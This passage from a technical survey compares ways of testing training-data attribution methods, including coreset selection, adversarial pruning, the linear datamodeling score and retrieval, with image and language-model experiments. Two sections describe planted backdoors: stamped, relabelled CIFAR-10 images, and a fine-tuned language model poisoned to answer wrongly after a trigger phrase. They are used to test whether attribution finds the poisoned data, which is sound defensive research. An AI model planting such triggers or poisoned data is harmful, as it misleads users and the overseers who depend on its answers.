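where b_i is the first-order benefit of example i and c(i, j) is κ(i, j)/N². Take a typical horse with a benefit of 5, a near-copy of it with 4.9 and a deer with 3. Let c be 4 within and between the two horse images, 2 for the deer with itself and −0.4 between the deer and either horse. The starting values are −3 for the typical horse, −2.9 for the copy and −2 for the deer, so the typical horse goes in first. After that, the copy's value is +1.1 and the deer's is −2.4. The method picks the deer, whereas sorting by first-order benefit would have picked the copy.

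Each step needs only dot products with precomputed quantities, so it involves no retraining. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best subset. The estimate describes what happens when examples gain weight in a model that has already learned from the whole pool, but the coreset test trains a new model on those examples alone. The method still does well in experiments, though the approximation doesn't guarantee that it will do so for very small subsets of other data.

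An earlier second-order correction, by Basu and colleagues, refines the estimate of how the parameters change but not the estimate of how the held-out loss responds. In the same experiments, it outperformed first-order influence, but for most subset sizes it still did worse than random selection. Its small subsets also came from only a few classes.

### Redundancy

A subset with balanced classes can still contain 500 near-copies of one horse. In coreset selection, this redundancy makes the subset perform worse than a random one, even with class quotas. In pruning, it produces a flat curve followed by a sudden drop. To check for redundancy more directly, a tester can use the attribution table to add up the scores that each query receives from the selected examples. If many queries have totals near zero while a few have very large ones, the selection keeps covering the same queries.

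#### Selection as an optimization

CDVM, which caps how much credit the selected examples can receive from any one query, turns this check into a selection rule. Brajovic and colleagues first train 5,000 models, each on a random 3% of the training data. The attribution for training example i and query q is the share of models trained on i that classify q correctly, minus the share of models trained without i that do. It ranges from −1 to 1.

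The optimization then assigns each training example a weight between 0 and 1, choosing weights that maximize the capped total and add up to the required subset size. Because the problem is linear, standard software solves it quickly. The examples with the largest weights form the subset. Requiring every weight to be exactly 0 or 1 would make the problem much harder to solve. In practice, only about a tenth of the weights fall strictly between 0 and 1, so selecting the examples with the largest weights changes the solution little.

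In a cluster model like the one with 95 examples, Brajovic and colleagues prove that CDVM keeps at least one member of every cluster if the subset has room for one from each. Their proof sets the cap to the smallest attribution that a single example gives to a query in its own cluster, so a second copy adds nothing. Their recommended default cap is the largest attribution in the table plus the subset size times the average attribution. This is usually much higher than the cap in the proof, so only experiments support the default.

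The tests of CDVM used six datasets from the OpenDataVal benchmark, each cut to 1,000 training examples, and kept between 5% and 30% of the data. The standard version had the best average result over 25 runs in 24 of 36 combinations of dataset and subset size. Tuning for individual datasets, partly by hand, raised this to 28. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the datasets, with CDVM in its standard version.

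| Method | CIFAR-10, 30% kept | CIFAR-10, 10% kept | CIFAR-10, 5% kept | nomao, 30% kept | nomao, 10% kept | nomao, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDVM | 59.8 | 52.5 | 43.1 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Banzhaf values | 59.2 | 43.8 | 33.2 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 66.4 |
| Random | 57.3 | 42.0 | 31.5 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 78.9 |

The comparison with Banzhaf values is the most informative, because CDVM without its cap amounts to ranking examples by Banzhaf value. With 5% of CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf ranking was less than two points better than random selection, while CDVM was almost twelve points better. When Brajovic and colleagues removed the cap and left the attributions unchanged, performance dropped severely. Much of what looks like a failure of the attributions therefore comes from averaging and sorting them.

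On the nomao dataset, the standard version did worse than random selection with 30% and 25% of the data. Brajovic and colleagues blame the many attributions close to zero. Training the models on 10% of the data instead of 3%, with a cap of 0.2 and a heavier penalty, raised accuracy at the 30% size to 87.2%. An older optimization method, which picks removals that change the model's parameters as little as possible, was still better at five of the six sizes. The comparison somewhat overstates the older method's performance because it used the best accuracy from any of that method's selections at each size.

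Training thousands of models is too much work for a routine check on an attribution method. But the optimization accepts any table of attributions, so a tester could give it the tables from TRAK, EK-FAC and other methods and compare the resulting coresets. The methods' scores have different units, but the default cap adjusts to the scale of each table. The optimization adds up the attributions for each query before it applies the cap, so it can discount a surplus but cannot detect when two examples are useful only together.

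### Difficult and mislabelled examples

Many attribution scores grow with the length of a training example's gradient, and difficult examples have long gradients. EL2N approximates that length from the network's prediction errors, so its results show what happens when examples are ranked by difficulty alone. The table gives test accuracy in percent from *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*. Training on all the data gave 95.30% on CIFAR-10 and 78.91% on CIFAR-100.

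| Selection | CIFAR-10, 30% removed | CIFAR-10, 70% removed | CIFAR-10, 90% removed | CIFAR-100, 30% removed | CIFAR-100, 50% removed | CIFAR-100, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.39 | 90.47 | 83.74 | 75.15 | 71.68 | 45.09 |
| EL2N | 95.44 | 91.62 | 38.74 | 77.13 | 68.98 | 8.89 |
| CCS | 95.31 | 92.68 | 85.92 | 77.15 | 73.83 | 54.23 |
| DUAL score only | 95.25 | 91.75 | 54.95 | 77.43 | 74.62 | 34.38 |
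| DUAL with sampling | 95.51 | 93.04 | 87.09 | 77.86 | 74.66 | 54.54 |

With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, training on the images that EL2N ranked hardest matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset. With 90% removed, it gave less than half the accuracy of training on a random 10% of the images. EL2N became worse than random selection somewhere between 70% and 80% removed on CIFAR-10, and between 30% and 50% on CIFAR-100.

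In 2022, Zheng and colleagues had already traced this collapse to poor coverage. They averaged the distance from each test image to the nearest selected image, measured in the internal representation of a network trained on all the data. They compared random selection with Forgetting and AUM, two other scores that put difficult images first. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, the average distance was 0.496 for both random selection and AUM, and 0.492 for Forgetting. With 90% removed, it was 0.589 for random selection but 0.631 for Forgetting and 0.646 for AUM.

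Their explanation is that easy images tend to lie in crowded regions, where many test images also lie. When most of the data remains, every method keeps plenty of easy images, but a small subset of the hardest images can leave the crowded regions empty. The same distance would also work for checking attribution rankings, because it needs no retraining and a tester can compare it with the distance for a random subset. The tester should measure distances with the same network for all methods, since otherwise the representation would change along with the selection.

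CCS, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps the difficulty scores but changes how they determine the selection:

1. Discard a fixed share of the hardest examples, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into bands of equal width.
3. Give each band an equal share of the places and fill them at random from that band.
4. If a band has too few examples, divide its unused places among the others.

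DUAL combines an example's difficulty with how much a network's predictions for it fluctuate early in training. To correct for small subsets, it draws examples at random, with probabilities that shift towards easier ones as the subset shrinks. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, this sampling raised accuracy from 54.95% to 87.09%. In both cases, a score that looked useless for small coresets worked well once the selection rule also included easy examples.

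If accuracy rises when the top-ranked examples are pruned, that is a sign of wrong labels. If the ranking uses absolute scores, the tester can repeat the test with signed scores to see whether harmful examples caused the rise. On a dataset with known label errors, the tester can also remove the mislabeled images before either test and compare the methods on the rest.

Difficult queries can also make a selection worse. Nagaraj and colleagues score a training example by how closely the changes in its loss during training follow the average changes for held-out images of the same class. They used Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores to assemble five held-out sets of 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. The set with the highest scores, which contains many atypical and mislabelled images, led to worse coresets at every size. Typical images generally worked better, but the most reliable set had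 the same mix of scores as the data it came from. An attribution test that uses only difficult queries, or only those that the model gets wrong, risks similarly poor selections.

### Failures of added scores

Adding scores can be unreliable even when classes are balanced and labels are clean. Hu and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where exact effects are available for comparison. They describe three ways a list sorted by score can miss the group whose removal changes a prediction most.

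Influence estimates can misrank examples even when only one is removed. The true effect of removing an example is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. An example with an estimate of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of 1.11. Another with an estimate of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 has a true effect of 1.6, but the influence function ranks it second. The correction is largest for outliers, so a method's estimates may correlate well with the true effects over the whole dataset and still rank the wrong example first.

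Correcting for leverage does not solve the problem of amplification. Suppose the data contain two copies of example P and two of example Q. Removing one copy of P changes the prediction by 1.0, and removing one copy of Q changes it by 0.8. Each copy of P has a leverage of 0.05, each copy of Q has a leverage of 0.4, and P and Q do not interact. If we rank the examples by individual effect and remove the top two, we remove both copies of P, which changes the prediction by 2.11. Removing both copies of Q would change it by 4.8, because each copy masks the effect of removing the other.

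Cancellation works in the opposite direction, so removing two points can change a prediction less than removing one of them alone. Suppose a line is fitted to 40 points, with the query in the middle and two of the points far out at opposite ends. Each of the two has a leverage of 0.2, and their cross-leverage, which measures how strongly one affects the fitted value at the other, is −0.15. If removing the first changes the prediction by 1.0 and removing the second changes it by 0.1, the formula that Hu and colleagues derive gives 0.93 for removing both. Both individual effects are positive, so a list sorted by individual effect includes the second point, even though it makes the group less influential. Such a list is certain to be right only when all cross-leverages are zero, and a single nonzero one can be enough to make it wrong.

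#### When re-scoring helps

An adaptive search removes one example, then recalculates the scores of the rest before choosing the next. Hu and colleagues found that this captures many of the interactions that a fixed list misses, in regression, classification and neural networks. In the cancellation example, removing the second point after the first has an effect of −0.07, so the search correctly leaves it in.

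Re-scoring doesn't solve the amplification example. After one copy of P is removed, removing the other has an effect of 1.11, while removing a single copy of Q still has an effect of only 0.8. The search therefore removes the second copy of P and never tests removing both copies of Q. Re-scoring accounts for interactions with examples already removed, but it misses benefits that appear only after several unpromising removals.

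For this reason, re-scoring is more dependable for building a coreset by deleting the lowest-scored examples than for pruning from the top. When only one copy is left, its score rises, so it survives. In the example with seven clusters, deleting this way with exact leave-one-out values and re-scoring would leave the best possible five examples. When pruning from the top, a tester who re-scores still has no reason to start on a large cluster.

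The possible gain from a better search depends on the data. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents an exact method for a class of problems in which the effect of removing a set depends on a single parameter. Across benchmark datasets from economics, biology, statistics and machine learning, greedy selection usually came close to the largest possible effect, although it often chose different examples. Two methods can therefore do nearly equal damage in a pruning test even though they select different examples. In data from a trial in Mongolia, however, greedy selection failed and continued to fail as the set grew.

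Re-scoring after every deletion is impractical for a large network. Re-scoring each time another 5% of the data is removed, as Harutyunyan and colleagues did, is a workable compromise. Every method should follow the same schedule, since one that re-scores more often has an advantage that does not come from its original scores.

### Whether a corrected test still measures attribution

One objection to all these remedies is that the corrected test evaluates the selection rule rather than the attribution scores. A quota fixes the number of examples from each class whatever the scores are, so the test no longer penalizes a method for badly misjudging whole classes. If the corrections go far enough, they could account for most of the result. Random selection with equal classes and a good spread of difficulty is already a strong coreset method, so adding poor attribution scores to it might still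 give respectable results.

The objection is right about what quotas hide, but the uncorrected test also has a selection rule, which is to average the scores over queries and take the highest-scoring examples. An attribution for one query doesn't imply that this is the right way to assemble a training set. In the CDVM results, imposing a cap on the same kind of attributions added ten points with 5% of CIFAR-10. Without the correction, an evaluator would blame the attribution method for a difference that came from the selection rule.

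The source of a correction's information also matters. The interaction term and the cap in CDVM use quantities from the attribution method, such as gradients or scores for separate queries, so they are likely to fail if those quantities are wrong. There is independent evidence that the interaction term improves the attribution itself. Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, retrained, and compared the actual change in test loss with the estimates. Adding the interaction term improved the rank correlation over first-order influence in all six combinations of dataset and model, in one case by 0.67. Class quotas and difficulty bands use outside information, so an improvement from them is weaker evidence about the quality of the scores.

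A correction borrowed from another method can also damage a good ranking. When Nagaraj and colleagues applied the difficulty bands from CCS to their own scores, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell at every coreset size. Their scores already favoured typical examples within each class, and applying the bands put less useful ones back in. A benchmark that applied the same correction to every method and published only the corrected results would have made this method look worse than it is.

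The fairest solution is to report results with and without the correction. A useful set of comparisons for either test would be:

- The original ranking against a plain random subset, which shows how the scores perform under the simplest rule.
- The original ranking against a random subset with the same number of examples from each class, which separates the effect of class composition from the choice of examples within classes.
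- The ranking with quotas against a random subset with the same quotas, which shows whether the scores identify useful examples once the classes are under control.
- A joint selection rule such as CDVM, applied to every method's attributions, which shows whether they contain information that averaging and sorting throw away.

The second comparison is especially useful for pruning. Suppose accuracy falls by eight points when a method's top-ranked tenth of the images is removed, and by seven when random images with the same class counts are removed. The method's choice of images within classes then adds only one point. In coreset selection, the same baseline can show that a method chooses images well within classes even when its subset does worse than a plain random one. If the method's subset reaches 25% accuracy, a plain random subset reaches 60%, and a random subset with the same uneven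 class counts reaches 20%, the method is picking good images but the wrong mix of classes.

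## How the two tests compare with other checks on attribution

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) divides the common checks on attribution methods into two groups. Checks in the first group compare attribution scores with the outputs of retrained models. Those in the second imitate a practical use, such as finding wrong labels or selecting training data. Adversarial data pruning fits the first group, and coreset selection fits the second. The first group also includes leave-one-out correlation, which compares scores with the effects of deleting single examples, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), one of the most widely used measures in recent work.

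### The linear datamodeling score

To compute LDS, which *TRAK* introduced, the tester draws M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. The tester trains models on each subset and records their output on a query q. The attribution method predicts the same output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. LDS measures how well these predictions put the subsets in order:

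G_q(S) = sum over each example i in S of a(i, q)

LDS = average over queries q of ρ( [G_q(S₁), …, G_q(S_M)], [F_q(S₁), …, F_q(S_M)] )

Here a(i, q) is the score of example i on query q, F_q(S) is the average output on q of models trained on S, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, ρ equals 1 − 6D/(M(M² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

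Suppose a method scores the five images in a training set for a query image of a horse. It gives 5 to a typical horse, 4 to a near-copy of that image, 2 to a plain horse, 0 to a frog and −1 to a deer. Each score is correct for the image on its own, but the near-copy adds only 0.2 if the typical horse is already in the training set.

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
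|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse, near-copy, plain horse | 11 | 7.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical horse, near-copy, deer | 8 | 4.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Typical horse, plain horse, deer | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Near-copy, plain horse, deer | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plain horse, frog, deer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. With a subset size of two, both retraining tests use the typical horse and its near-copy. Deleting them reduces the output to 1, the lowest that deleting any two images can produce. Training on them alone gives 5.2, whereas training on the typical horse and the plain horse would give 7. The same scores, with the same LDS, are therefore optimal for pruning but not for coreset selection.

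#### Random subsets and extreme subsets

The random subsets used to compute LDS hardly ever resemble the training sets in the two retraining tests. If T is the top-ranked tenth of CIFAR-10, a random half of the data contains about 2,500 of T's 5,000 images, with a standard deviation of 34. Coreset selection trains on only those 5,000 images, and pruning trains on none of them. A random half with none of them would be about 75 standard deviations below the mean. Random subsets also contain all ten classes in nearly equal numbers, so LDS doesn't measure what happens when a ranking leaves out a class.

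Redundancy causes a similar blind spot. In the cluster model with 95 examples, the chance that a random half misses all 30 members of cluster B is less than one in a billion. The output on B's queries is then the same for practically every subset, so the scores have no variation to predict. In a real network, most of the remaining variation on such queries could be training noise.

Noise lowers LDS even for a perfect method. If each subset gets only one training run, and the noise between runs has the same variance as the true outputs across subsets, perfect predictions have a Pearson correlation of only 0.71 with the measured outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise. They make LDS a better estimate of the same quantity, but the subsets are still random.

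*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that LDS assesses only sums of individual scores, so it cannot distinguish two models of the data that assign the same scores but different interactions between examples. The paper therefore evaluates removal effects and subset selection separately, and retrains on the selected subsets to measure how useful they are.

#### How LDS varies with the data

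Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* how much LDS depends on the experimental setup. Their method, BIF, randomly perturbs a trained network's parameters and measures whether the losses on a training example and a query rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10, they varied the size of the portion of the training set they attributed, and retrained on random subsets containing 10% to 70% of that portion.

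LDS improved for every method as the set of attributed images shrank. Kreer and colleagues explain that removing a few images from a small set changes it proportionally more. BIF scored higher than EK-FAC on the smaller sets and slightly lower on the larger ones, though the gap on the larger sets was within the margin of error. When they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, BIF's LDS was 0.110, about half of EK-FAC's 0.221. Which method had the higher LDS therefore depended on both the kind and the amount of data.

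Kreer and colleagues also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment with five seeds. BIF, EK-FAC and a gradient similarity score agreed closely within each seed, but LDS varied substantially between seeds. They suggest that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effects of individual examples.

Their setup may have contributed. The network they attributed had trained for eight epochs, but the retrained networks for only one. Their printed formula also correlates predictions and outcomes across queries for each subset, whereas the usual definition correlates them across subsets for each query. Some queries have a high loss whatever the training set, so a correlation across queries partly reflects how difficult the queries are.

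### Finding the images behind a backdoor

In a retrieval test, the experimenter plants the cause of a prediction and checks whether an attribution method finds it. Tailor and colleagues took 50 CIFAR-10 training images from each class (1% of the training set in total), gave them the label of the next class, and stamped a small black-and-white pattern in the corner, using a different pattern for each class. This type of manipulation is called a backdoor. The trained network misclassified nearly every test image with a pattern, while its accuracy on clean images was unchanged.

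For each of 100 stamped test images, the correct answers are the 50 training images with the same pattern. Recall at 50 is the share of these 50 images that a method ranks in its top 50. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r over the test images, where r is the rank of the first correct training image. A test image counts as zero if r is above 100.

| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
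|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| GradDot | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| RepSim | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| InfoGain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

On average, TRAK found fewer than one of the 50 stamped images per query, no better than random selection. For some queries it ranked one stamped image near the top, but not the other 49. RepSim retrieved the stamped images almost perfectly, although TRAK had beaten it and every other existing method in the CIFAR-10 brittleness test.

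The damage from removing training images does not always match their responsibility for a prediction. Deleting several hundred images of a class can make a borderline prediction fail because it weakens the class as a whole, even if none of those images was a specific cause. Conversely, deleting ten of the 50 stamped images would probably leave the backdoor working, although all 50 helped create it.

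TRAK's low recall probably comes from the low weight it gives to training images whose labels the network predicts confidently. The network has learned the patterns almost perfectly, so the stamped images should score close to zero. RepSim and InfoLoss don't use the network's error on the training image. Gradient compression is a less likely cause. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) warns that too few random projections can keep TRAK from finding influential examples, but InfoLoss used the same 4,096 projections and found every stamped image.

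The brittleness test used ordinary test images and the retrieval test used stamped ones, so TRAK's low recall doesn't prove that it chose the wrong images for ordinary predictions. A more direct comparison deletes the training examples that a method selects for the backdoor itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a language model fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. When they retrained without the tenth of the data that the best version of TracIn ranked highest, it worked 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the 500 poisoned examples. TRAK found few of the poisoned examples, and deleting its selection left the backdoor largely intact. Retrieval and removal agreed here because both concerned the same behaviour.

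A retrieval test depends on the accuracy of its answer key. *TRAK* includes an experiment on FTRACE-TREX, a dataset that marks which training sentences express a given fact. BM25, a keyword search, retrieved the marked sentences better than TRAK did. The researchers then fine-tuned language models without the sentences that each method had selected, and tested them on 50 facts that the model had learned only from this data. Removing TRAK's selection significantly changed the model's answers, but removing all the marked sentences did not. The marks showed which sentences expressed a fact, but were a poor guide to where the model had learned it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, Tailor and colleagues had confirmed that the patterns controlled the predictions.

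### One method at different levels of sparsity

TRAK and RepSim differ in many ways. DualDA allows a narrower comparison because its setting C changes how many training examples have non-zero scores while the rest of the method stays the same. In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) varied C from 10⁻⁹ (dense scores) to 10 (sparse scores). The table shows which end of the range did better.

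| Check | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreset selection | Sparse | Sparse | Sparse |
| Adversarial data pruning | Dense | Dense | Sparse |
| LDS | Sparse | Dense | Dense |
| Shortcut detection | Dense | Dense | Dense |
| Identical subclass test | Dense | Little effect | Dense |
| Mislabelling detection | No effect | No effect | Sparse |

Shortcut detection resembles the backdoor test, but the labels stay correct. Yolcu and colleagues added a box or frame to some training images of one class, so the network learned to associate the mark with that class. They then checked whether the attributions for marked test images of other classes pointed to the marked training images. In the identical subclass test, they merged pairs of dissimilar classes under one label and checked whether the five highest-scored training images came from the query's original class.

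Coreset selection and shortcut detection need opposite settings of DualDA. With the top tenth of the training images, moving from the densest to the sparsest setting raised accuracy by 58 percentage points on MNIST, 34 on CIFAR-10 and 30 on AwA2. Yolcu and colleagues suggest that a sparse SVM picks out a representative sample. Shortcut detection aims to find every marked image, and an image with a score of zero can't stand out from the rest. On MNIST, DualDA failed at shortcut detection with C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹, but was perfect with C = 10⁻⁹.

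Pruning works better with the dense setting on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but with the sparse setting on AwA2. This reversal is weak evidence about attribution because tied scores may explain the AwA2 result.

On CIFAR-10 and AwA2, two of the three datasets, LDS is better towards one end of the range of C and coreset selection is better towards the other. Choosing C by LDS on these datasets would therefore tend to produce worse coresets. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because extreme values of C also reduce the SVM's own accuracy on both datasets, which may affect the results.

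### The choice of counterfactual

Li and colleagues argue that attribution methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities. An influence score is defined only after three choices:

- the behaviour, such as the loss on a query or the network's output for one class
- the intervention, such as deleting an example or raising its weight
- the training process that follows, such as one gradient step or full retraining.

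Two methods based on different choices can produce different rankings even when both are exact. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch and distinguish it from approximation error, which occurs when a method estimates its intended quantity badly.

They tested the argument with a simple classifier on Fashion-MNIST, for which they could calculate the effects accurately. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rankings based on the output for one class and on the query's loss had a τ of 0.408, so about 70% of pairs kept their order. Rankings based on deleting examples and on substantially raising their weight had a τ of 0.771. Rankings based on one gradient step and on an influence function had a τ of 0.043, which means they were almost unrelated.

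These choices also affect retraining results. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, Li and colleagues used TracIn to find harmful images and deleted the top tenth. Accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when they attributed the output for the correct class, but only 1.06 points when they attributed the loss. No choice was best for every attribution method.

Coreset selection and pruning both retrain from scratch and measure performance on the test set. Pruning deletes the selected examples, while coreset selection deletes all the others. In the cluster model, this difference was enough to reverse a ranking even without approximation error.

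If the choice of intervention explained the whole disagreement, scores designed for one intervention should do best on the matching test. This was only partly true of InfoLoss and InfoGain. InfoGain was far better at coreset selection, as expected, but it also led for most of the CIFAR-10 brittleness test, where InfoLoss should have done better. One possible reason is that greedy search works poorly for InfoLoss.

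The framework also defines influence for one example at a time, whereas both tests change thousands. It therefore doesn't account for redundancy or class imbalance within a selection, either of which can change a coreset result without changing the counterfactual that the scores are based on.

Approximation error probably contributes too. Li and colleagues found that estimates based on a linear approximation became less accurate as the intervention moved further from the trained model. Pruning the top tenth of examples changes the model much less than training on that tenth alone, so a small coreset is a harder case for these methods even if their scores are accurate for small changes. A tester could separate this error from a mismatch in the intervention by using a model small enough to retrain for every example, measuring the exact effects of adding and deleting each one, and running both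 tests with the two resulting rankings and the estimated one.

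## The two tests on language models

Training a language model with billions of parameters from scratch for every subset takes too much compute. Researchers instead start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict ordinary text, and repeat only the fine-tuning, a stage much shorter than pretraining that uses examples of the desired behaviour. Some also use LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In the *DATE-LM* benchmark, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples with LoRA takes 1.5 hours on one graphics processor.

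Language-model researchers mostly select data for one target task, such as school mathematics, and use examples of that task as queries, whereas an image coreset has to cover the whole test set. Gradient-based methods need a warm-up, in which the researchers fine-tune the model briefly on random examples. They compute the scores from the resulting model, then go back to the pretrained weights and fine-tune on the selected examples.

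They measure performance by loss, accuracy or F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital is Paris", the F1 score is only 0.4, although the answer is correct.

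Pruning takes much more compute than coreset selection in this setting. With a pool of 200,000 examples, a coreset test that keeps 10,000 fine-tunes only on those, but a pruning test that removes 10,000 fine-tunes on the remaining 190,000, which would take more than a day at the speed above. This may be why the removal experiments below use small training sets and planted behaviours instead of pruning a large pool.

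### Keeping 1,000 examples per task

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained an attribution method to predict the results of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, and recorded each resulting model's loss on held-out examples. They then trained a small text encoder, AirRep, to rank the subsets correctly for each held-out example q. AirRep scores a subset S by

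f(q, S) = Enc(q) · (sum over each example i in S of α_i Enc(i))

Enc turns a text into a vector. The weight α_i grows with the size of the dot product between the vectors of i and q, so a few closely related examples can determine most of the score. Generating the training data took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. After that, AirRep needs no gradients and is about 80 times as fast as LoGra, an influence function that compresses gradients.

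The coreset test used FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. The pool had 100,000 training examples, and each of the 66 tasks had up to 100 test examples. For each task, the training examples were ranked by their best rank across the test examples, and a fresh model was fine-tuned on the top 1,000. The test was run on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At every size, all the methods beat random selection except DSIR, which compares the frequencies of short word sequences. Training on AirRep's selections worked about as well as training on the full data.

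Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their method, also called STRIDE, keeps the model fixed and learns a small correction to its output for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. Each correction has to improve predictions on its own subset while leaving other predictions almost unchanged, so it imitates the effect of training on that subset. For a given query, they collect the changes in loss due to the corrections in a vector y and choose the scores w that minimise

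½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The matrix M records which examples belong to each subset, and the second term pushes scores towards zero. There are far fewer subsets than examples, so the scores can be recovered only if few examples matter. In theory, if k of n examples matter, the method needs on the order of k log(n/k) subsets. On FLAN, a typical query had 32,873 non-zero scores, which would require tens of thousands of subsets, but the paper's largest setting used 1,000. The theory therefore offers little support for the FLAN scores, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

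The table gives the average F1 from the coreset test, in percent, next to each method's LDS on FLAN.

| Selection | Average F1 over 66 tasks | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.97 | – |
| TF-IDF | 49.47 | 0.025 |
| LESS | 49.51 | 0.164 |
| STRIDE | 49.65 | 0.193 |
| AirRep | 49.66 | 0.211 |
| LoGra | 49.94 | 0.133 |

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity after adjusting them with the optimiser's running averages. TF-IDF matches texts by their distinctive words and uses no information about the model. Its LDS is close to zero, so its scores are almost useless for predicting how a model trained on a random subset will perform, yet its coresets came within half a point of the best. Beating random selection by six or seven points on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates contributions well. The published error ranges of 22 to 24 points measure variation between tasks,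 not between training runs, so they give no basis for ranking the five methods.

The gains also varied widely across tasks. Sun and colleagues report that, for the 3-billion-parameter model, F1 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, rose from 5.75 with random examples to 43.33 with those selected by AirRep. So low a score with random examples probably means that the model was answering in the wrong form, such as long sentences, and that the selected examples taught it to answer briefly. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the same model scored 43.57 with random examples, compared with 31.63 for LESS, 30.28 for LoGra and 26.53 for AirRep. Random examples also gave the best score on this task with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A thousand other trivia questions can supply few of the facts needed, but that doesn't explain why the selected examples did worse than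 random ones.

Both studies measured F1 on the same test examples they had used to select the training data, which puts random selection at a disadvantage.

### Keeping 5% of the pool for a larger model

Attribution did worse in two experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. *DATE-LM* selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples from Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions and responses, separately for each of three targets: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (varied reasoning problems). The queries were 8 or 100 examples of the target task. The table gives the results in percent.

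| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| GradCos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

GradCos, which the benchmark calls Grad Sim, and LESS both scored below the random average on all three tasks. The three random draws differed by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 1.0 on the other two tasks, so most of these deficits are small by comparison. Only RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations of texts and uses no gradients, had a clear advantage on two tasks. The benchmark ran LESS with gradients from one checkpoint, whereas the original method uses several, so the full method might have done better.

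Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from a different pool of about 270,000, again 5%, for each of seven tasks. Their queries came from a validation set or held-out training examples, which avoided the overlap in the FLAN experiments. They ran each selection with five seeds. The table shows four of the tasks and the average over all seven.

| Selection | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average |
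|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 56.46 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| First-order influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 48.66 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 62.11 | 76.73 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 52.19 | 57.60 | 61.09 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.69 | 30.94 | 63.43 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

First-order influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, and on GSM8K its accuracy was less than half that of random selection. LESS beat random selection on four tasks, but its overall average was lower because of its results on GSM8K and AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options. Its 8.82% on AQuA is well below the 20% expected from guessing, so the fine-tuned model probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. On the other five tasks, LESS averaged about 75.5% and random selection 73.9%.

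The interaction-aware method beat random selection on all seven tasks. It differs from first-order influence only in the interaction term, which raised the average by 9.5 points. First-order influence was clearly worse than random, and adding the term made it the best method in the comparison. On GSM8K, however, both methods based on text similarity did better. Heo and colleagues suggest that this is because GSM8K problems are short and alike, so finding near-identical examples in the pool works well.

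### Selecting data for pretraining

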